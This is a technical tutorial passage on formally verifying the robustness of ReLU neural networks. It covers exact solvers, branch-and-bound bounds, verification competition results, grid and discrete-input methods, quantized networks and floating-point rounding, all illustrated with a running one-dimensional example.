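The margin is 0.5 + 0.5x + h. With z = 1, x must be at least 0 and the smallest margin is 0.5. With z = 0, h is 0 and the smallest margin is 0, at x = −1. The margin therefore first reaches zero at distance 1, which is the exact radius.

A solver can also find the radius without a binary search by minimising the distance from x0 subject to the margin being at most 0. Here that condition requires x to be at most −1, so the radius is again 1. The l1 and l-infinity distances can be written with linear constraints, while l2 needs a solver that accepts quadratic ones.

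The solver first lets each binary variable z take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating z from the inequalities gives h ≤ u/(u − l) · (t − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, so the solver starts from that relaxation. It then fixes binary variables one at a time where the bound is not good enough, which usually avoids trying all their combinations.

Loose values of l and u weaken the relaxation from which an exact solver starts. When the pre-activation of b2 is 0, the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.25 with exact bounds, but up to 0.75 with the interval bounds of −1.5 and 1.5. Methods such as Fast-Lin therefore help exact solvers, because better bounds leave fewer neurons uncertain and tighten the relaxation of those that remain.

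### Walking outward through activation regions

GeoCert, introduced in 2019 by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, extends the single-region method of Croce and colleagues to as many regions as necessary. It starts in the activation region that contains x0 and keeps a list of distances, sorted from nearest to farthest:

1. For each face of the current region, it solves a convex problem to find the distance from x0 to that face, and adds it to the list.
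2. If the margin reaches zero inside the region, it adds the distance to the nearest such point.
3. It takes the nearest entry from the list. If the entry is a point where the margin is zero, its distance is the exact radius. If it is a face, GeoCert enters the region on the other side and repeats the process.

For the input −0.25 in the worked example, the first region runs from −2 to 0. Its faces are at distances 0.25 and 1.75, and the margin reaches zero within it at distance 0.75. GeoCert processes the face at 0.25 first and enters the region from 0 to 4, which adds only a face at distance 4.25. The nearest remaining entry in the queue is then the zero-margin point, so the exact radius is 0.75, whereas the single-region method could certify only 0.25.

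GeoCert can stop early with a valid certificate, because the margin is positive at every distance below that of the last entry it removed from its queue. It also works in l2. Its weakness is that a ball of useful size around an image can contain far too many regions to visit.

LayerCert (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) reduces the work by using the order of the layers. The first layer divides the input space into large regions, and the second layer subdivides them. In the worked example, the first layer has a single region from −2 to 4, which the second layer splits at 0. LayerCert explores this hierarchy instead of treating all the small regions alike, so it can solve fewer and smaller convex problems. It can also use a fast bound to rule out a change of decision in a large region without subdividing it.

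### Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

The most successful current verifiers also split neurons into cases, but they bound each case with backward substitution instead of a linear program. The bounds are usually looser, but branch and bound can compensate with more splits, and each case is faster to bound. A method that is 100 times faster can bound all 64 combinations of six neurons being active or inactive in less time than the slower method needs for one case.

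A split adds information that ordinary backward substitution cannot use. Take the worked example with a ball of radius 0.9. Fast-Lin's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.75 · 0.9 = −0.175, so the query is undecided. Splitting on b2 gives two cases:

- If b2 is off, the margin is 0.5 + 0.5x, which is at least 0.05 on the ball. This case is settled.
- If b2 is on, the margin is 0.5 + x. Its minimum over the whole ball is −0.4, at x = −0.9, which is worse than the bound before the split.

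The second bound is poor because it includes inputs where b2 is off. Beta-CROWN, the method behind the second half of the name alpha-beta-CROWN, includes the condition by means of a multiplier. When b2 is on, its pre-activation, 0.5x, is at least 0. Subtracting a nonnegative multiple β of it can therefore only lower the margin:

g ≥ 0.5 + x − β · 0.5x

This holds at every input in the case, so the minimum of the right-hand side over the whole ball is a valid lower bound. With β = 2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, the exact minimum for this case. Both cases now have positive lower bounds, so one split certifies the ball. The same calculation works for every radius below 1.

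For a radius of 1.1, the case with b2 off has a minimum of −0.05 at x = −1.1. The neuron is off there, so x = −1.1 is a true counterexample and the search ends.

In a larger network, each split adds one multiplier. The program adjusts the multipliers and the alpha-CROWN slopes together by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any point because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once. When a case has no uncertain neurons left, the best multipliers give the same value as a linear program, which is exact for that case. The search is therefore complete in principle.

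Alpha-beta-CROWN combines this search with the cutting planes described earlier. For smaller networks, it can instead pass the bounds from alpha-CROWN to a mixed-integer solver. Kaulen and colleagues also describe Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition that discards parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and tightens the pre-activation bounds for the rest. It cut the running time by more than half when the property being verified was the stability of a controlled system.

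For networks with few inputs, splitting the input region can work better than splitting neurons. In the worked example, halving the ball at 0 has the same effect as splitting on b2, and each half has tighter pre-activation bounds. With hundreds of pixels, halving one input at a time would create far too many boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers mostly split neurons.

### LipMIP: encoding the backward pass as well

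LipMIP uses a mixed-integer program to compute the exact local Lipschitz constant. The encoding above describes how the network computes its output. Jordan and Dimakis add the steps of the chain rule to this encoding so that the program can maximise the gradient norm over the region.

The same binary variable z links the two parts. In the forward pass, it records whether a neuron is on, and the constraint l · (1 − z) ≤ t ≤ u · z keeps it consistent with the pre-activation. In the backward pass, the derivative y that reaches the neuron has to be multiplied by z. If y lies between lo and hi, the product s satisfies

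- lo · z ≤ s ≤ hi · z
- y − hi · (1 − z) ≤ s ≤ y − lo · (1 − z)

These constraints give s = y when z is 1 and s = 0 when z is 0. The numbers lo and hi must be known in advance, and LipMIP gets them from Fast-Lip's calculation. Taking absolute values or a maximum at the end, for the l-infinity or l1 constant, requires only more constraints of the same types.

In the worked example, with a ball of radius 1, the derivative is 0.5 + 0.5z. The program sets z = 1, which any x from 0 to 1 allows, and returns 1.

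Encoding the forward pass rules out combinations of ReLU slopes that no input produces. Consider ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.01) on a ball around 0. Fast-Lip bounds the derivative between 0 and 2 because it allows both neurons to be active at once. LipMIP requires x to be at least 0 for the first neuron to be active and at most −0.01 for the second, so it returns the correct Lipschitz constant, 1.

If we remove the 0.01, both neurons switch at x = 0, and the constraints allow both to be on at that single point. LipMIP then returns 2, although the function is the identity and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The theorem that LipMIP is exact assumes a network in general position, which excludes this case. Without that assumption, LipMIP's answer is still a valid upper bound.

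### How close the fast bounds come

Exact solvers show how loose the fast methods' bounds are, at least on small networks. The table gives more results from Jordan and Dimakis's comparison of these methods with LipMIP's exact values, on the same digit classifiers and synthetic data as before. The digit classifiers had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The region was a small l-infinity ball for the digits and the whole unit cube for the synthetic data. LipLP is LipMIP with its binary variables allowed to take any value between 0 and 1.

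| Method | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | exact | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On the digits, Fast-Lip's constant gives a quotient g(x0)/L that is 61 percent of the exact constant's, and takes about 1/35,000 of the time to compute. On the synthetic data, the quotient falls to 20 percent of the exact one because many more neurons can switch in such a large region. LipLP improves little on Fast-Lip there, so most of the error comes from relaxing the neurons, and a better solver for the relaxation would not remove it.

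LipSDP has the smallest error of the fast methods on the synthetic data, but its error on the digits is large. Its bound is global, so it doesn't tighten when the ball is small. The bound is also designed for l2, and converting it to l-infinity loosens it more with 784 inputs than with ten.

LipMIP's running times on the digits had a standard deviation as large as their mean, which is typical of exact solvers. Two similar queries can take very different amounts of time.

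Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to find exact l-infinity robustness radii for MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. The numbers in brackets show how many times larger the exact radius is.

| Method | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 0.0270 (2.9) | 0.0142 (4.8) |
| Fast-Lin | 0.0309 (2.5) | 0.0229 (3.0) |
| Linear program for every neuron | 0.0319 (2.4) | 0.0246 (2.8) |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |

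Weng and colleagues summarise the gap as a factor of 2 to 3, which is right for Fast-Lin but not for Fast-Lip on three-layer networks. Their methods were more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The linear programs close very little of the gap, which is consistent with the convex relaxation barrier.

These factors may not hold for larger networks. Reluplex was infeasible with 1,024 neurons per layer, so only attacks were available to give an upper bound on the exact radius.

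### What complete verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP runs every tool on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. In 2025, seven tools completed the main track, which had 16 benchmarks:

| Tool | Main technique | Score | Properties reported as true | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
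| alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with fast bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

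Zonotopes and star sets are families of polytopes that a program can propagate through a network's layers. In exact mode, a star-set method splits the set in two at each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative over that set. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, it records the reason and avoids that combination later. SobolBox concludes that a property is true when its search finds no violation, so it is not a sound verifier. The organisers counted 55 of its results as incorrect.

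Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The 2026 results are consistent with this. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck is a new tool that Wehbe and Bak created over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines linear bounds and adjustable slopes with zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor.

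The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries, on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which average 141 seconds per query. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, or 59 percent of the queries. The other 41 percent includes false properties, for which the correct answer is a counterexample, and queries the tool did not resolve.

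One benchmark illustrates the progress since Reluplex. It consists of 186 queries on 45 networks that give aircraft collision-avoidance advice, and each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Verification originally took from seconds to days per query, and some queries never finished. Each query now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

The competition's success rates do not carry over to ordinary images, because the teams that propose benchmarks often remove queries that are too easy. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed every image on which its attack succeeded and every image that a method like CROWN could easily certify.

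Kaulen's results on certifiably trained networks are more representative because they cover 10,000 test images for each of six networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
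| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5 percent) timed out. These networks were trained to be easier to verify, so the share would probably be higher for ordinary networks.

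Undecided images can matter when comparing networks. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. But because some images timed out, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 percent, and the standard network's from 66.0 to 72.6 percent. These ranges overlap, so even after 1,000 seconds per image, the results do not show which network is more robust. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts alone took more than 16 days of computation.

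## Exact verification over finite sets of inputs

The methods so far let an input take any real value in the ball, but many inputs are more restricted. A pixel in an ordinary stored image has one of 256 levels, and a digital sensor reports one of a fixed number of readings. If the possible inputs form a finite set, a program can in principle verify a network by running it on each one, without a relaxation or a solver.

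Researchers use the word "discrete" for three different problems, and a proof for one does not automatically settle the others:

- The inputs themselves are finite in number, as with 8-bit pixels or lists of synonyms.
- The inputs are continuous, but the verifier evaluates the network only on a grid of points laid over the region.
- The network's own arithmetic is quantized, which means that it stores weights and intermediate values as integers with a few bits.

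### Discrete and continuous radius

A certificate for a continuous ball covers every discrete input inside it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, a certified l-infinity radius above 2/255 covers every stored image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most two levels.

A radius that is safe for a discrete set of inputs may not be safe for all real inputs. Suppose the worked example accepts only multiples of 0.4. The margin is 0.3 at −0.4, 0.1 at −0.8 and −0.1 at −1.2, and it is positive at every allowed input greater than 0. The nearest failing input is −1.2, so the discrete radius is 1.2, while the continuous radius is 1. A proof that all multiples of 0.4 closer than 1.2 are safe therefore doesn't extend to real inputs such as −1.1, which fails.

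The gap can be much larger. With steps of 3.2, the nearest allowed inputs are −3.2 and 3.2, where the margins are 0.1 and 3.7. The margin is also positive at every other multiple of 3.2, so no allowed input fails and the discrete radius is infinite. No allowed input lies between −3 and −1, where the margin is negative.

The relevant radius depends on where the change happens. Someone who edits a stored image can set pixel values only to the 256 levels. But if the software resizes the image or averages neighbouring pixels before passing it to the network, the network receives values between the levels, and a certificate that covers only the levels no longer applies.

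For word substitutions, the allowed changes are a finite list of synonyms for each word rather than a ball, and the network receives each word as a vector. If ten words in a sentence have four synonyms each, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, versions of the sentence, which a program can check one by one. With thirty such words there are about 10^21, too many to check individually. A verifier can instead enclose the vectors of each word and its synonyms in a box and use linear bounds. A proof for the boxes covers every version of the sentence, but the boxes also contain vectors that don't represent any word. In the worked example, suppose that 0 stands for a word and −3.2 for its only synonym. Both have positive margins, but the interval between them includes −2, where the margin is −0.5. No continuous method can therefore prove the interval safe, although checking the two inputs is enough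 to prove the substitution safe.

### Searching a region in small steps

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, search a region by repeatedly changing the input. They call each change a manipulation, and in their experiments it raises or lowers some of the coordinates by a fixed step. The search applies every available manipulation to x0 and then to each result, following each path until the next step would leave the region. It checks at every point whether the class has changed. The boxes that the steps span must cover the region.

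If the network is safe on the whole continuous region, this search finds no class change, whatever steps it uses. The reverse holds only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that none can be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose class differs from the class at both ends. A class change inside a minimal step therefore always shows at one of its ends. Huang and colleagues prove that if all the manipulations are minimal and the search finds no class change, the region contains none.

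In the worked example, the step from 0 to −3.2 is not minimal, because it can be split at −2, where the decision differs from that at both ends. Steps of 0.4 are minimal, since the failing interval has length 2 and no such step can jump over it. A search with these steps finds the same decision at 0, −0.4 and −0.8, and so proves the ball of radius 0.8 safe. However, we know the steps are minimal only because we already know where the margin is negative, which the verifier is supposed to find out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing that "computing minimal manipulations is not practical".

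"Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks" gives an example of how a search can miss a failure. It uses a ReLU network with two inputs, trained to separate the points above a curve from those below it. The first search tested nine points in a square around one input, spaced one unit apart in each direction. All nine had the same class, although the curve passed through the square. The paper's tool, DLV, then repeated the search in the first hidden layer with finer steps and found a point with a different class. If DLV had found no such point, that still would not have proved the square safe.

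For discrete inputs, the refinement can stop once each step changes a pixel by one level. No allowed value lies between the ends of such a step, so the search is exhaustive. Searching a whole image this way would take far too long, so DLV changes only selected neurons and treats groups of them as independent. On VGG-16, it reported that one photograph of a street sign was safe for changes to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. This result applies only to the chosen neurons and steps, and does not certify a ball around the photograph.

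### From grid points to the cells around them

A Lipschitz constant supplies the missing information about what happens between grid points. Let L be a valid constant for the margin on the region, in the l-infinity norm, and let h be the distance between neighbouring grid points. The covering argument has four steps:

1. Give each grid point a cell that contains all inputs within h/2 of it. Together the cells cover the region.
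2. Evaluate the margin at each grid point.
3. Within a cell, the margin falls by at most L · h/2. If the margin at the grid point is larger than that, it is positive throughout the cell.
4. If every cell that touches the ball passes this test, the ball is certified.

The argument needs no knowledge of the network beyond L and the ability to run it.

The worked example has L = 1 for balls of radius up to 4. With h = 0.4, a grid point passes if its margin is above 0.2. All the points to the right of 0 pass, as do 0 and −0.4, with margins of 0.5 and 0.3, but −0.8 fails with a margin of 0.1. The cell around −0.4 ends at −0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6. With h = 0.2, the margin must be above 0.1, the last passing point on the left is −0.6, and the certified radius is 0.7. Finer grids approach the exact radius of 1, while the quotient g(x0)/L stays at 0.5. The margins at several points show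 how g changes in each direction, which L does not.

A looser constant requires more grid points. Backward Fast-Lip gave L = 1.5, so with h = 0.4 a grid point needs a margin above 0.3. The margin at −0.4 is exactly 0.3, so the cell there fails and the certified radius is 0.2, which covers only the central cell. At h = 0.2 the two constants happen to certify the same radius, 0.7, but certifying the ball of radius 0.9 with equal cells takes 10 cells with L = 1 and 19 with L = 1.5.

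The numbers of cells needed for each input multiply, so if each input needs 10 cells, two inputs need 100 and eight need 100 million. The required step is roughly proportional to 1/L, so reducing L by a factor of 1.5 reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 1.5^d for d inputs. This factor is about 58 for ten inputs and 10^138 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. The reduction for the digit image doesn't help in practice, because far too many cells would remain to check.

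The cells are less favourable in other norms because their corners lie further than h/2 from the centre. With d inputs, the distance to a corner is √d · h/2 in l2 and d · h/2 in l1. For 784 pixels, the l2 distance is 14 times the step h.

### DeepGame

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses this argument to bound the exact radius from above and below. In its tool, DeepGame, one player picks a group of pixels and the other changes a pixel in that group by one step. When the two cooperate, their best result is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid.

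DeepGame finds upper bounds with a randomised tree search, which plays many games and keeps the closest adversarial example. For lower bounds it uses A*, a search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial path. A* ranks each altered image by its distance from the original plus the further distance that is certainly safe, which is the altered image's margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. DeepGame gets this constant by adding the Lipschitz constants of the two class scores. The margin's own constant is never larger than this sum, so bounding the margin directly would make the ranking more accurate and allow a coarser grid.

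On one image of a handwritten 4, the search placed the exact l2 radius between 0.012 and 2.84. If one level is 1/255, the lower bound equals changing a single pixel by three levels. Each step of the search took from minutes to hours. On two other digit networks, Fast-Lin's average certified l2 radius was more than 35 times as large as this lower bound and took less than a second per image to compute. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepGame can keep improving its bounds, but the gap between them grew as the search could change more pixels within the same budget. Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed is polynomial in the number of steps across the region and exponential in the number of inputs.

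By their main theorem, the distance to the nearest failure on the grid overestimates the exact radius by at most half a cell's diagonal, provided that every grid point in the region passes the margin test for its own class. Neighbouring cells touch, so if each cell has a single class, the whole region must have that same class. Apart from exact ties, the theorem therefore applies only to regions without any adversarial example. In the worked example with steps of 0.4, the points −0.8 and −1.2 lie on either side of the decision boundary, and both fail the test. The covering argument alone can still prove a lower bound, as above.

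A larger Lipschitz constant requires a smaller step and therefore more grid points, contrary to Wu and colleagues' statement that the number of points is inversely proportional to the constant.

### Counting changed pixels

The l0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ, however large the differences are. For 8-bit images, it is feasible to enumerate every image within a small l0 distance of a given image. Each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can change to 255 other levels, so 199,920 images differ from it in exactly one pixel. For two pixels, the number is already about 20 billion.

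*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reduces these numbers with a coarse grid. Its tool, L0-TRE, tries every set of t pixels and, in the experiments, four values for each pixel in the set. This requires 3,136 images for one pixel, 4.9 million for two and 5.1 billion for three, so the search went up to t = 3 only on images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, where 79 million are enough. The tool runs many of these images through the network at once on a graphics processor. On the reduced images, changing the decision took about 2.1 pixels on average.

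Ruan and colleagues state that the lower bounds guarantee safety for every possible value of the changed pixels. Their proof does not establish this, for two reasons. First, they compare only grid points. A pixel value can be up to 0.125 away from the nearest grid value, so the confidence score may fall by a further 0.125 times the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is above 8, this error term exceeds 1, the whole range of the score. They derive the term but leave it out of the proof. Second, the algorithm tests only the altered image in which the predicted class loses the most confidence. With three or more classes, that image may keep its class while another altered image changes class. For example, the predicted class may fall to 0.40 in the tested image and remain the highest because two other classes have 0.30 each, but fall only to 0.45 in another image where a different class has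 0.50. Computing the margin between the predicted class and each other class would remove the second problem.

### Placing the points adaptively

A uniform grid wastes evaluations where the margin is large. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, instead choose each new point according to the values found so far. With a single input, their tool, DeepGO, works as follows:

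1. Evaluate the function at both ends of the interval.
2. Draw a line falling at rate L from each end towards the other. The function cannot lie below either line, so the point where they meet gives a lower bound.
3. Evaluate the function at that point, which splits the interval in two.
4. Repeat the process on the part with the lowest bound, until the bound is close enough to the lowest value found.

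In the worked example on the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 with L = 1, the margin is 0.05 at the left end and 1.4 at the right. The lines meet at x = −0.675, at a height of −0.175, so the result is undecided. The actual margin there is 0.1625. After two more evaluations, every part has a positive lower bound and the ball is certified. This takes five evaluations in total, compared with ten for equal cells. With L = 1.5, it takes seven instead of 19.

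For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches: each evaluation for the first input requires a complete search over the second, and so on through the remaining inputs. If each search took five evaluations, eight inputs would need about 390,000 evaluations. The number of neurons affects only the time for each evaluation. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds, while SHERLOCK, a tool based on mixed-integer programming, took almost eight minutes and Reluplex timed out. In tests on larger inputs, eight pixels varied over their whole range and the rest were fixed. For one image of a zero, the confidence in the correct class stayed between 74.36 and 99.98 percent, so changing those eight pixels could not change the classification. With 256 levels per pixel, enumerating the same region would take about 10^19 evaluations.

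DeepGO's weak point is the constant L. To speed up the search, DeepGO can estimate L as the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does not affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but the search may stop before then. In the worked example, the margin is 0.1 and 0.5 at the ends of the interval from −3.2 to 0. The slope between them is 0.125, and a factor of 1.2 gives an estimate of 0.15. The lower bound is then 0.06, within 0.04 of the lowest value found. With the tolerance of 0.05 used in the digit experiments, the search could stop there and report a positive margin, although the margin falls to −0.5 at x = −2. As with CLEVER, an estimate from sampled slopes cannot support a proof. Replacing it with an upper bound from Fast-Lip or RecurJac fixes this, but the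 search then needs more evaluations.

### Making the inputs finite

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a layer in front of the network that rounds every input to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, so running it on all of them verifies any property of the combined system exactly, without reasoning about what happens between grid points.

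They tested this on the aircraft collision-avoidance problem from the verification competitions. The networks approximate a large table of scores, so the table's own values are a natural grid:

| Input | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 32 |
| Angle to the other aircraft | 41 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | 41 |
| Own speed | 4 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 4 |

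The product is 860,672 states. Jia and Rinard trained two networks of their own because the original training data was unavailable. Running all the states through the network on one processor core took 0.384 seconds for the network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and 0.866 seconds for the one with seven hidden layers of 100. The resulting outputs can be used to check any number of properties.

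For comparison, Jia and Rinard chose property 9, which usually takes verifiers the longest. It concerns a small part of the input space with 60 states, and checking them took 0.002 seconds on either network. ReluVal, a verifier for continuous regions, took 0.622 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Jia and Rinard describe the speed-up as tens of thousands of times, which is right for the larger network, but it is about 300 times for the smaller one.

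The selection of 60 states appears to leave some out. By the paper's definition, a check must include every state to which a permitted input rounds, even if that state lies outside the permitted range. The angle to the other aircraft may go down to −0.4 radians, which lies between the grid values −0.314 and −0.471 and rounds to −0.471. Including −0.471 gives three angles instead of two, and so at least 90 states. Checking the missing states would take negligible extra time, and the run over all 860,672 states already includes them.

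The enumeration proves a property of the network with the rounding layer in front. The original network may behave differently between grid points, and its exact radius can be larger or smaller. In the worked example, rounding the input to multiples of 0.5 sends inputs just beyond −0.75 to −1, where the margin is zero, so the radius falls from 1 to 0.75. With multiples of 0.3, inputs up to −1.05 round to −0.9, where the margin is still positive, so the radius rises to 1.05. The proof is therefore useful only if the deployed network keeps the rounding layer. Jia and Rinard found that this layer took about 2 percent of the running time. They also cite simulations in which rounding to the nearest table entry still gave effective advice.

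The method depends on having few inputs. Three inputs with 256 levels each have about 16.8 million combinations, which would take about 7.5 seconds to check at the speed of the smaller network. A digit image in which each of the 784 pixels may stay the same or move one level up or down has 3^784 versions, or about 10^374. At the same speed, one day is enough to check every version if only 23 pixels can change this way.

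### Integer variables in an exact solver

An integer program can search a finite set without checking every member. The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network already has a binary variable for each uncertain neuron, and discrete inputs add more integer variables.

In the worked example with steps of 0.4, the extra constraint is x = 0.4k, where k is a whole number. To find the nearest failing input, the solver first lets k take any real value and finds x = −1, which corresponds to k = −2.5. It then splits the problem into k ≥ −2, where the margin is always positive, and k ≤ −3, where the nearest failing input is −1.2. The solver returns 1.2, the exact discrete radius, after this one split. For an 8-bit image, each pixel gets a whole-number variable for its level. For word substitutions, each candidate word gets a 0-or-1 variable, and the variables for one position must add up to 1.

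These variables can make the problem harder, because the solver may have to split on hundreds of pixels as well as on neurons. They are needed only when the continuous region contains a failure, to determine whether any allowed input also fails.

### Networks with quantized arithmetic

Many devices run networks with 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers to save memory and energy. A neuron in such a network adds up products of integers, divides the sum by a power of two, rounds the result, and clips it to a fixed range, so the sloping part of the ReLU becomes a series of steps.

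*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of a network with two inputs that produces scores of 0.4993 and 0.6404. When its weights and values are rounded to sixteenths, the scores become 0.5 and 0.625, so the margin shrinks from 0.141 to 0.125. Rounding can also increase a margin, so either the original network or its quantized version may be robust when the other is not. The worked example shows both effects if we round its last constant, 3.5, to a whole number. Rounding to 4 makes the margin at x = 0 and the radius both zero, while rounding to 3 gives a margin of 1 and a radius of 2. A certificate for the real-valued network therefore does not establish whether the quantized one is robust, unless it also allows for the rounding errors.

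Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains every problem in NP and, most researchers believe, harder ones. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, so the theorem suggests that quantization makes verification harder.

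The proof relies on very wide integers. It starts from logical formulas in which some variables must work for every value of k others, and stores a whole table of answers in a single number of 2^k bits. The problem's description can still be short because it gives the width in binary, so a width of one million takes only 20 digits. Real devices use widths such as 8 bits. When the width is fixed, one can confirm a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, so the search for one is back in NP. The theorem therefore does not show that 8-bit networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones.

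Quantized networks are still harder for existing tools to verify. An uncertain ReLU has two linear pieces, while an 8-bit neuron can have up to 256 constant pieces, so splitting into pieces creates many more cases. The first verifiers for quantized networks translated every bit into logic. Henzinger and colleagues made this approach up to three orders of magnitude faster by identifying constant variables in advance, using as few bits as possible for each of the others, and removing repeated calculations.

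QVIP uses integer variables in place of bits. This makes rounding simple to express, because an integer y is the rounded value of t if the two differ by at most 1/2, apart from a rule for ties. Extra 0-or-1 variables handle the clipping. The encoding is exact and needs at most four times as many constraints as neurons. As with real-valued networks, computing interval bounds beforehand identifies neurons that never reach a clipping limit, so some variables can be removed.

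Zhang and colleagues found that QVIP was about a hundred times faster than the previous best tool on networks quantized to several bits, and that it settled more queries in the same time. It handled regions in which each pixel may change by up to 30 levels. Such a region can contain about 10^1,400 images, far too many to check one by one. However, the networks were small, with only 64 to 100 hidden neurons. The paper gives their size as 858 to 894 neurons because it also counts the 784 input pixels and ten outputs.

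The tool also computes the exact l-infinity radius by binary search. The radius is a whole number of levels from 0 to 255, so the search needs at most eight queries if the solver resolves each one. The experiments used these radii to compare networks trained with different numbers of bits. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 10 bits, but robustness could improve greatly with more bits. A developer who chose the number of bits by accuracy alone would not notice this difference in robustness.

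### Choosing between enumeration, integer programs and continuous bounds

For a real-valued network with many inputs, a continuous bound is the natural first attempt even when the inputs are discrete. Computing it takes seconds or less, and a proof for the continuous region covers every allowed input in it. A failure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show that any allowed input is unsafe. Suppose the inputs of the worked example are multiples of 0.4 and the region is the ball of radius 1.1. A complete continuous verifier might return x = −1.05, which is a real counterexample but not a multiple of 0.4. The nearest allowed inputs are −0.8, which is safe, and −1.2, which is outside the ball. In this case, running the network on the five allowed inputs in the ball proves the discrete property.

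Enumeration is the better choice whenever there is enough time to evaluate the network on every input. It works with any type of layer, gives an exact answer, and takes the same time whether or not the network is robust. It suits controllers with a few sensor readings, single-pixel changes, and short lists of synonyms. If the few inputs are continuous and adding a rounding layer is not acceptable, a grid with a proven Lipschitz constant can replace enumeration, though it needs finer steps as the margin approaches zero.

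An integer program is worth using when there are too many inputs to list and a continuous bound cannot answer the question. This happens when the continuous region contains failures at points that may not be allowed inputs, or when the network computes with integers. In the second case, even an exact result for the real-valued network would describe a different function. Integer programming limits the size of the network that can be verified, because the solver may need to split on pixels, neurons and rounding steps.

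## Whether a certificate holds for the program that runs

Most of the certificates so far describe networks that compute with real numbers. Programs usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. The computed margin can therefore differ from the margin in the proof, and if the margin is small enough, the decision can differ too.

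### Rounding and the order of additions

The most common format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits and float16 only 11. One float32 operation normally changes a result by at most one part in 17 million, but even an error this small can reverse a sign when large numbers cancel. Near 100 million, float32 can store only multiples of 8. Suppose a margin is the sum

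100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 − 2

The exact value of 100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 − 2 is 1. In single precision, a program that adds from left to right rounds 100,000,003 to 100,000,000, gets 0 at the next step, and returns −2. A program that cancels the two large numbers first returns 1. The results have opposite signs, so the two programs reach opposite decisions.

Developers rarely choose the order of additions. Libraries split long sums among processor cores and use different algorithms on different hardware. *TAO* (2025) lists the order of additions, the merging of several operations into one, and variations in scheduling as reasons deployed networks can give different outputs for the same input.

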